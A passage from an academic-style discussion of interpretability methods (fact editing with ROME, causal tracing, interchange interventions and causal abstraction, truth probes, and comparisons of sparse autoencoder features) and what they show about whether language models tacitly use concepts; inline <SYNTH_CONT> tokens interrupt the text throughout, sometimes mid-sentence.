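Budding considers these results preliminary evidence that language models contain causal common factors. Changing one layer altered the answers to many wordings of a question and left answers about other subjects largely unchanged, as Davies's condition of causal systematicity predicts. She cautions that neither score reaches 100 per cent. Perhaps some edits miss the common factor, or perhaps common factors in distributed networks have no sharp boundaries. The score for neighbouring subjects, however, should be compared with the unedited model's score rather than with 100 per cent. The unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer in only 78.1 per cent of cases, and editing lowered this by 2.7 points. In GPT-J, editing lowered the score by 4.1 points.

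The paraphrase scores, however, are weaker evidence than they look, because the paraphrases change the words around the subject but always keep its name. In these models a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the vector at "Needle" is the same whether the sentence continues "is in downtown" or "is located in the city of". The edit therefore acts on much the same vector in every paraphrase, apart from the influence of any text before the name. The later layers do turn the new value into "Paris" for many wordings, which is a real finding, but the test does not show whether the edit would carry over to a description such as "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair".

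Meng and colleagues also report that their edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. A state that played the role of the concept of the Space Needle in every thought about the tower should be used for both sentences. ROME therefore seems to change something narrower than a concept, an association from one name to one property.

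### Editing where tracing finds nothing

Meng and colleagues thought the success of their edits confirmed the tracing results, since both pointed on average to the middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two agree for individual facts. They used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect in the feedforward layers, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and then tried editing the fact at each of nine layers.

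They measured the tracing effect as the fraction of the lost probability that restoration recovers. In an example about the Space Needle, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.462 would be an effect of one half. Their main measure of an edit's success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best where tracing locates the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the layers that people usually edit.

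ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also considered results from three other editing methods and four other editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It helped most in a contrived problem that copied the set-up of causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. The main conclusion held when the model, the dataset or the method of localisation was changed, but the experiments covered only short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

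Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. A toy model makes this easy to see. Suppose each layer adds a number to a running total, and the model answers "Seattle" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. Only layer 12 stores the fact:

| Change | Layer 6 adds | Layer 12 adds | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 | Seattle |
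| Silence layer 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Rewrite layer 6 | −6 | 3 | −3 | Paris |

Rewriting layer 6 works perfectly, although layer 6 played no part in producing the original answer. The same explanation applies to the experiments on erasing facts. "Erasing" there meant adjusting weights until the right answer became improbable, and a layer can do that by cancelling what another layer adds.

Later work on editing fits this explanation but does not test it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of ROME's change can reveal which layer was edited. ROME adds this change to the old matrix, whose contents remain. Some researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at a software library's default layer.

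### What remains of localisation

Tracing found strong local effects for many facts, so the findings of Hase and colleagues don't imply that facts have no particular location. When they repeated the analysis using only facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, the results were nearly the same. A change elsewhere in the network can therefore override even a fact with a fairly definite location.

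Many facts are more plausibly stored in several locations, because information about a subject builds up gradually over the layers. Davies's conditions allow a mechanism to be spread out in this way, but a spread-out mechanism is harder to confirm by switching parts off.

The two methods also measure different things, as Hase and colleagues argue. Tracing identifies activations that carry information about the answer, while editing identifies weights that can control it. Neither method alone identifies the weights that normally produce the answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence for localisation. Someone correcting a model may have to choose which layer to edit by trial and error, even when tracing gives a clear result.

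This also weakens the argument for causal common factors, without refuting it. A successful edit shows that the edited model has a common factor for the new fact, because ROME has just installed one. It also shows that the original model's later layers can read a property from the subject's vector and use it under many wordings. Whether the original model relied on a common factor for "Seattle" depends on what it did before ROME changed its weights.

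### Swapping a state between two inputs

An interchange intervention stays closer to the network's normal operation than methods that create a new value for a state, as ROME does, or delete the state, as Lovering and Pavlick did in their causal test. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and replaces a state in the first run with the corresponding state from the second. If the state plays the role of a certain concept, the researcher can predict the new output from an explicit algorithm that contains the concept.

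Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. There are four inputs, each 0 or 1, in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. A simple algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and finally compares the two results. A network can do the same task with four hidden units in its first layer,

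h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃),

and four in its second,

g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄.

The output is max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99(g₃ + g₄)), where zero means "true" and anything above zero means "false". The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together represent whether the first pair matches, which it does when they are equal. To test this, one can run the network on (1, 0, 1, 0) but give h₁ and h₂ the values that they have for (0, 0, 1, 1):

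| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Algorithm's answer | First layer | Second layer | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | No | No | True | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, true |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Yes | Yes | True | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, true |
| First input with h₁ and h₂ from the second | Yes | No | False | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01, false |

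The network normally answers "true" to each input, but the algorithm predicts that it will answer "false" when the two are combined, and it does. The two original answers alone would give no reason to expect this.

A failed swap shows that unit h₁ alone cannot represent the match. For the input (0, 1, 1, 0), h₁ is already zero, so swapping in another zero changes nothing, although the algorithm predicts a change to "false". In the second layer, g₃ is zero exactly when the first pair matches, so a probe could read the match from it without error. Yet if we run the network on (1, 0, 1, 0) and replace only g₃ with its value from the other input, the output is still "true". The rest of the network therefore does not use g₃ as the algorithm would.

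If every such swap has the predicted result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Changing the network and translating its final state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that:

translate(run(changed network)) = run(correspondingly changed algorithm).

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, specifies this by assigning each variable a separate group of units, as the example assigned h₁ and h₂ to the first match. Real networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023)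 uses this proportion to measure how closely an algorithm describes a network.

A successful match would be strong evidence that the network uses the concept tacitly, because that one result would show that the concept has a location, a consistent state and the right effects.

### Any algorithm in any network

Early tests of this kind swapped the activations of particular units. But a concept may lie along a direction that involves many units, in which case no group of units is the right one to swap. Researchers therefore translate the activation vector into new coordinates, swap one or more of these, and translate back. This translation, called an alignment map, must be reversible so that no information is lost. In distributed alignment search, an algorithm learns the map from examples by adjusting it until the swaps have the predicted results. The original version allowed only rotations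 of activation space and similar linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be anything reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of texts and of digital images.
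- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some activation vector would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The small network with two pairs fails the second condition because the inputs (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set all four units in its first layer to zero. After that layer, the network cannot run an algorithm that still has to distinguish them. Large networks seldom discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the condition.

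The proof assigns a new code to every activation vector that can ordinarily occur, and each coordinate of the code is enough to identify the input. The coordinate for "the first pair matches" therefore determines whether the pair matches, but only because it determines everything else about the input too. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, which usually produces a code that belongs to no ordinary vector. Since the map can translate that code into any unused vector, the proof uses one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that suitable vectors exist, and there are always enough of them because the inputs are countable and the possible vectors are not. The map is in effect a very large look-up table that contains the algorithm's answers.

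A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They began with the matching task, using four numbers in place of each 0 or 1 and a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the network much less well in the third layer than in the earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network represents the two matches. With flexible, non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. The flexible maps were more than 80 per cent accurate even on networks with random weights, where guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

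In a second experiment, Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters had to complete stories such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, which represented which friend does the giving. Only the larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent for untrained models of every size. The untrained models can't do the task, so they fail the theorem's fifth condition, and the experiment extends the result to cases the proof doesn't cover.

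Flexible maps failed on one algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first item and does all the comparing later. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. A flexible map could fit over 99 per cent of 1,000 training examples, but never more than 55 per cent of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think the map lacked the capacity for such a complicated function.

### Meaning read in through the map

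The theorem gives a new reason to worry that the meaning of a network's inner states comes from outside the network. Interpreting a state by its causal role seemed to avoid this problem, because the interpretation's predictions could turn out false. But if researchers may choose any map after seeing the results, no result can count against their interpretation. The concept is then only in their map, just as the words on Fodor and Pylyshyn's diagrams were only in the drawing.

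This problem arose in philosophy after Hilary Putnam and others proposed in the 1960s that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to those of the computation. Critics replied that this condition was too easy to satisfy, and later accounts, such as David Chalmers's, required the system's parts to have the right causal relations. Causal abstraction belongs to this stricter tradition, but the theorem shows that causal relations are not enough if the parts can be defined in any way. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that looser rules for mapping may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

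The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with the story about the mango, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's own. But this restriction assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues therefore describe a dilemma in which a linear map may miss a concept that the network uses, while an unrestricted map can find one that it doesn't use. They share the intuition in favour of linear maps but say they can't justify it formally.

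Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the unit's value is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the position along the direction is −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Both sentences continue with "is" because the second value is −1 in each.

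If the alignment map is instead a rotation by 45 degrees, one of the new coordinates is proportional to the sum of the two numbers. The sum is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. Giving the man's sentence the woman's sum, while keeping the difference between the two numbers unchanged, produces (0, 1), and the verb becomes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the unit for gender is connected to nothing. This happens because the sum varies with gender, but changing it also changes the other unit, which does control the verb. Ordinary sentences would expose the mistake, because the unaltered model writes "is" for the woman too, unless the two features always went together, as the ears and pupils did in the cat-and-dog photographs.

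The paper reports that distributed alignment search found such "parasite features" in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A related dispute began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues showed that swaps can change the output through directions that ordinarily have no effect on it. Wu and colleagues replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with that. That may be true if the aim is to control the model, but a claim of tacit use is about what the model does without intervention, so a direction that ordinarily has no effect can't support it.

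So a restriction on the form of the map needs support from other tests. The most useful test is to apply the map to cases that differ in kind from those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, even complex maps no longer matched the algorithm to an untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well. A look-up table has no entries for new names, so a map that succeeds with them must depend on some regularity in the network. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about implementation are best pursued in connection with generalisation and prediction. McCoy and colleagues applied the same principle to GPT-OSS by withholding combinations of words and roles from their formula.

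It is also useful to test a map on an untrained network. If the map is as accurate with random weights as with trained ones, its accuracy is evidence about the map and the task, not about what the network learned. It also helps to run a separate test on the direction from which the map reads a concept. In the verb example, setting the gender unit to zero while the model processes ordinary sentences would leave every verb unchanged, which would show that the model doesn't use the unit.

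The strictest restriction is to settle the map before training, so that researchers can't adjust it to fit the results. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network on swaps as well as on ordinary examples, so that chosen parts of it come to behave like the variables of a given algorithm. But because the researchers give those parts a meaning in advance, as the designers of concept bottleneck models do, the method can't show which concepts an ordinary language model has learned to use without such help.

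## Evidence from comparing contexts, training runs and models

A concept is reusable, so when a state has the right effects in sentences about cities, researchers still need to check whether the network uses the same state in sentences about animals, in negated sentences, or late in a long conversation.

Consistency can mean three things. One network may represent a concept in the same way in every context. Two networks with the same design and training examples, but different random starting weights, may learn the same representation. Networks with different designs may also learn the same representation. Tacit use requires only consistency across contexts, and only over the range of tasks in question. A network that used a single mechanism for truth on every sentence would use the concept of truth even if no other network had such a mechanism.

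Comparing networks can help show whether a concept comes from the network or from the researcher's method. The researcher chooses the probe, the examples and the way of dividing up activation space, and any of these choices could introduce a concept that the network lacks. If the concept appears again when a network is trained from a different random starting point, it is less likely to be an accident of one run. It may still result from the task, or from analysing every network in the same way.

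### Comparing directions

Suppose researchers estimate the direction for a concept in two contexts and get u in one and v in the other. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Another measure is transfer. The researchers train a probe in one context and test it, unchanged, in the other. They often score it by the AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a reversed ranking.

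Negation is a good test for a truth probe. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are both true, but only the first names a country that goes with Paris. Imagine a layer with two activations. The first is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The second is positive if the city and the country go together and negative if they don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". If their sizes are a and b, a true affirmative statement gives (a, b) and a false one (−a, −b), while a true negated statement gives (a, −b) and a false one (−a, b). A simple probe takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one:

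| Sizes (a, b) | Direction from affirmative statements | Direction from negated statements | Cosine | AUC of the affirmative probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 | 1 |

In the last row the probe transfers perfectly although the two directions are 53 degrees apart, so the two measures can give different results. In every row, a probe that read only the first activation would classify every statement correctly. A failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that the network has no common state for truth. In affirmative statements truth and "goes together" always coincide, as ears and pupils do in the cat-and-dog photographs, and the probe has learned a mixture of the two. Training it on both kinds of statement would remove the mixture.

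### Truth in different sentences

A pattern close to the one in this table occurs in a real model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on simple affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes between layers 4 and 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. The probes in the middle layers transferred well to negated statements.

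Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation connected with truth lay along a general truth direction and how much lay along a direction that reverses under negation. The shares were about 0.1 and 0.38 at layer 7, and about 0.33 each at layer 12. In later layers the general direction had the larger share. Bürger and colleagues had earlier looked only at layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, which Poulis and colleagues regard as a stage in the processing. The failure in the early layers does little to weaken the case for tacit use, because a network may need several layers to work out whether a statement is true, and we should expect a consistent state only after that.

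Transfer was worse for statements that require several steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, or an equation with three operations. For these statements, truth became readable at later layers and the directions were less stable. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the direction. These results may not mean that the model lacks a single state for truth over this wider range. The researchers labelled each statement by whether it was in fact correct, and the model may have failed to work out some of the sums, which would leave no judgement for a probe to find.

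Other results are more favourable. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported truth probes that transferred between topics, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could explain the transfer. In two sizes of Llama 2, probes trained on statements about cities and their negations had accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. A classifier given only the wording of the statements scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

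The probe does not seem to create the direction either. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that four kinds of probe had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, and that all four scored 1.0 with the trained weights. The flexible alignment maps failed this kind of control.

Representing truth may still take more than one direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a direction for "true" with a separately estimated direction for "false". If the two concepts were opposite ends of one axis, the cosine between their directions would be about −1. The average over 16 models was less negative, and the probe that generalised better gave the less opposed directions. A network could have separate states for "true" and "false", so that lacking one would not necessarily mean having the other.

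### Truth over a conversation

All these statements had little text before them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied the effect of adding more. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions together with each possible answer, and trained a linear probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For each question they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question contributes 3 to the total. If the scores later become −1 and 1.5, it contributes −2.5, because the wrong answer now scores higher along the probe's direction.

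A short prompt was enough to place false answers further along the "factual" direction than true ones. In it, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model's side of the exchange gave a few reversed answers. The probe might have learned which answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, so that the new probe had to track facts even when the expected answers were reversed.

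They then replayed longer conversations to the model. In one, the model's side discusses its own consciousness. In another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the improved probe continued to work. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", its scores reversed. The model's own answers changed too:

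| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation (%) | Accuracy after the conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General facts (consciousness conversation) | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 |
| Chakras | 77.8 | 0 |

The direction may have been consistent all along but wrongly labelled, in which case this isn't a failure of representational consistency. In a scripted argument for and against machine consciousness, the scores moved back and forth as the model switched sides. They changed much less after science-fiction stories, which are openly fictional. Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing. If so, "what the present character would sincerely claim" describes the direction better than "factual". This would explain why the direction still worked for general questions, since a character who claims to be a god can agree that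 sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. It would also explain why the improved probe no longer failed on opposite day, when nobody sincerely claims what they say. Similarly, the state that the self-driving car's designer labelled "red light" turned out to mean "something to stop for".

The experiments do not settle the matter, because they cover only a few conversations and the researchers read the activations after the answer had been given, so they could not test whether those states affected it. In separate experiments they altered activations before the answer, and the same alteration sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Whichever reading is right, a probe that works as a lie detector on short prompts may give the opposite result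 after a long conversation.

### Comparing networks by their distances

Comparing two networks is harder, because a direction in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Philosophers argued about this well before language models. Paul Churchland had proposed that an activation vector's position fixes its meaning, so that similar concepts occupy nearby positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this state-space semantics and attacked it in 1992. They argued that positions are comparable only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings. To find out whether your concept of a dog resembles mine, we would first have to find out whether your dimensions mean the same as mine, which raises the same problem of comparing meanings. People also differ in how many neurons they have and how these connect.

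Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we can ignore the dimensions and compare distances. (A longer version of their paper followed in 2000.) The method has three steps:

1. Present the same m inputs to both networks and record the activation vectors of their hidden layers.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of vectors, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances.
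3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Three imaginary networks and three colours are enough to see how it works:

| | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Yellow | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 7) | (3, 0) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (1, 9, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Distance from red to yellow | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Distance from red to blue | 4 | 8 | 4 |
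| Distance from yellow to blue | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Correlation with network X | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Networks X and Y have different numbers of units, and Y's distances are twice as large as X's, but the pattern of distances is the same. X and Z both have two units and have the same vector for yellow, but their patterns are opposite.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They described each sample in four different codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three of the codes expressed the measured light at various wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as overlapping bumps of activity. The fourth numbered the samples from 001 to 627. The hidden layers of networks that used the same code and differed only in their starting weights had correlations above 0.87, and those of networks using different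 wavelength codes had correlations above 0.8. In a second experiment with 3 to 10 hidden units, networks of different sizes with the same code had an average correlation of 0.93. Their hidden layers correlated only weakly with the inputs (0.23 for the decimal code), so the networks had evidently reorganised the colours rather than just copying them.

Churchland accepted Laakso and Cottrell's method as an answer to the objection about different dimensions, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The method does answer that objection, but the evidence that different "species" converge is weaker than it looks, because the three wavelength codes were quite similar to begin with. The decimal and bump codes had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and about 0.6 with the binary code. Only the code that numbered the samples was really different, and in the second experiment the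 networks that used it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those that used decimals. Laakso and Cottrell attributed the low correlation to shorter training.

### What a high correlation can hide

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated the colour experiments with similar results, then tried the method on networks that recognise faces. One collection had 8 photographs of each of 10 people, and the other had 11 of each of 15. Networks with 5 to 25 hidden units were similar by Laakso and Cottrell's measure, with average correlations of 0.83 and 0.74. When Townsend averaged the vectors for each person and compared only the distances between these averages, the correlation fell to 0.07 for both collections. For networks with 80 hidden units, the correlation remained high when only the averages were compared, at 0.81 and 0.82.

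This can happen, for example, if red, yellow and blue in the last table are three people instead of colours, with two photographs of each person that give identical vectors. In network X, the 15 distances between photographs are then three 0s, for the pairs showing the same person, and four each of 3, 4 and 5. Network Z has the same numbers, but with the 3s and 5s exchanged. The correlation between the two lists is about 0.66, even though the networks rank the pairs of people in opposite orders of resemblance. Most of the correlation comes from keeping photographs of the same person together, which any network that has learned to recognise the people will do.

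The measure can also miss an agreement. Suppose a hidden unit turns negative sums into zero. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither the network's output for any input nor the role of any unit, but that unit now dominates the distances. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with a closely related method, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced in *Representational Similarity Analysis* to connect measurements of brain activity with behaviour and computational models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trace contradictory findings from such comparisons to mistaken inferences about mechanism.

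Fodor and Lepore raised another objection that no measure of distance was likely to remove. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters. If everything a person knows affects the distances, their patterns for "grandmother" will have little in common, although both have the concept. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations cannot help Churchland answer this objection. That seems right, because all their networks learned from the same colour samples with the same five labels, so none had information that the others lacked.

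A theory of tacit use can avoid much of this dispute because it doesn't need the meaning of a state to depend on its distance from every other state. One network may place red near purple and another near yellow. Both may still have a mechanism that mediates every step involving red, but the distances cannot show whether they do.

### One network, many dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder picks out directions in a layer without being given a list of concepts, so a natural check is to train a second one and see whether it picks out the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same language model and the same text in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights. Any disagreement must therefore have come from the method of analysis rather than the language model.

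Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once for the weights that determine when a latent is active and once for the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of them. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one were missing from all the others.

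Latents without a partner could still be meaningful. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way of dividing up activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report less discouraging results. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using a common type that keeps only the 64 most active latents for each token. About 52 per cent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Switching off unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions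 than switching off stable ones, even when they switched off four times as many unstable latents to allow for how seldom these are active. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

The unstable directions from one run lay in much the same subspace as those from another. A small example shows how two autoencoders can agree on a subspace and on none of the directions in it:

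| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Second run | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

Each set consists of three directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and any vector in the space is a weighted sum of the directions in either set. The highest cosine between a direction from the first run and one from the second is 2/3, which is below 0.7, so the two runs share no latents. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. Directions that lay in a shared two-dimensional subspace reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the others reappeared almost always. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

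If it does explain one, the concept has a location, but that location is a subspace rather than a single direction. The researcher can say that this subspace contains something about word fragments, but the autoencoder gives no reason to prefer one direction within it. An intervention might give a reason, if it shows that the later layers respond to only one of those directions.

The features an autoencoder learns depend on the amount of text as well as the starting weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with ones trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents had a close counterpart in the full version after training on 5 million activations, and 29 per cent after 50 million. At 50 million, reconstruction was nearly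 as good as in the full version, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has settled on particular features. Pairing latents can also mislead when cosines are moderate, as when a latent for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.
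- Fel and colleagues tie the directions to typical examples in the data.
- Wang and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order, so that the first few have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can by themselves.
- Cho and colleagues train the autoencoder on text that the language model has generated.
- An older type of autoencoder, with a sparsity penalty and no fixed number of active latents, is much more stable. In GPT-2 only 0.3 per cent of its latents were unstable, but it accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, against 89 per cent for the type with 64 active latents.

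Some of these remedies could make autoencoders agree only because researchers adopted the same convention. If everyone starts from the same random weights, for example, their autoencoders will match perfectly, but the match will be no evidence about the language model. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same random seed, and they suspect that earlier success in matching features between layers depended on this. Pooling is safer in this respect because it selects latents that appeared independently in separate runs.

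Even independent agreement needs a comparison. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents largely disappeared, although an automatic procedure still found plausible descriptions for many latents. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, while the descriptions did not. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues in which the features of different language models spanned similar spaces. This fits the pattern within a single model, where subspaces are easier to reproduce than individual directions.

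### Concepts from masked inputs

It is also possible to look for consistent concepts without opening the network. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, examined a method that Ren and colleagues had introduced, in which a "concept" is a set of input variables that affect the output jointly. Their example is the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, which neither word suggests by itself. Write v(T) for the network's output when only the variables in T are visible and a neutral value, such as the average, replaces the others. The effect of a set S is then

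I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. For two variables this comes to

I({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

which is what the two contribute together beyond their separate contributions. The next table works it out for an imaginary network that scores a phrase for the meaning "beginner", and for the self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light.

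| Variables in the set | Score for "beginner" | Effect I | Car's output (1 = stop) | Effect I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "green" / pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| "hand" / red light | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of effects | | 2.0 | | 1 |

The effects always add up to the output for the complete input, whatever the function. So the fact that a network's output divides into such concepts is no evidence that the network has them, as Li and Zhang acknowledge. The concepts we find also depend partly on which kinds of combination we allow. The car's rule is "pedestrian or red light", but the formula adds a third concept, "pedestrian and red light", that counts *against* stopping. Li and Zhang also allow "or" combinations, which shortens the list of concepts.

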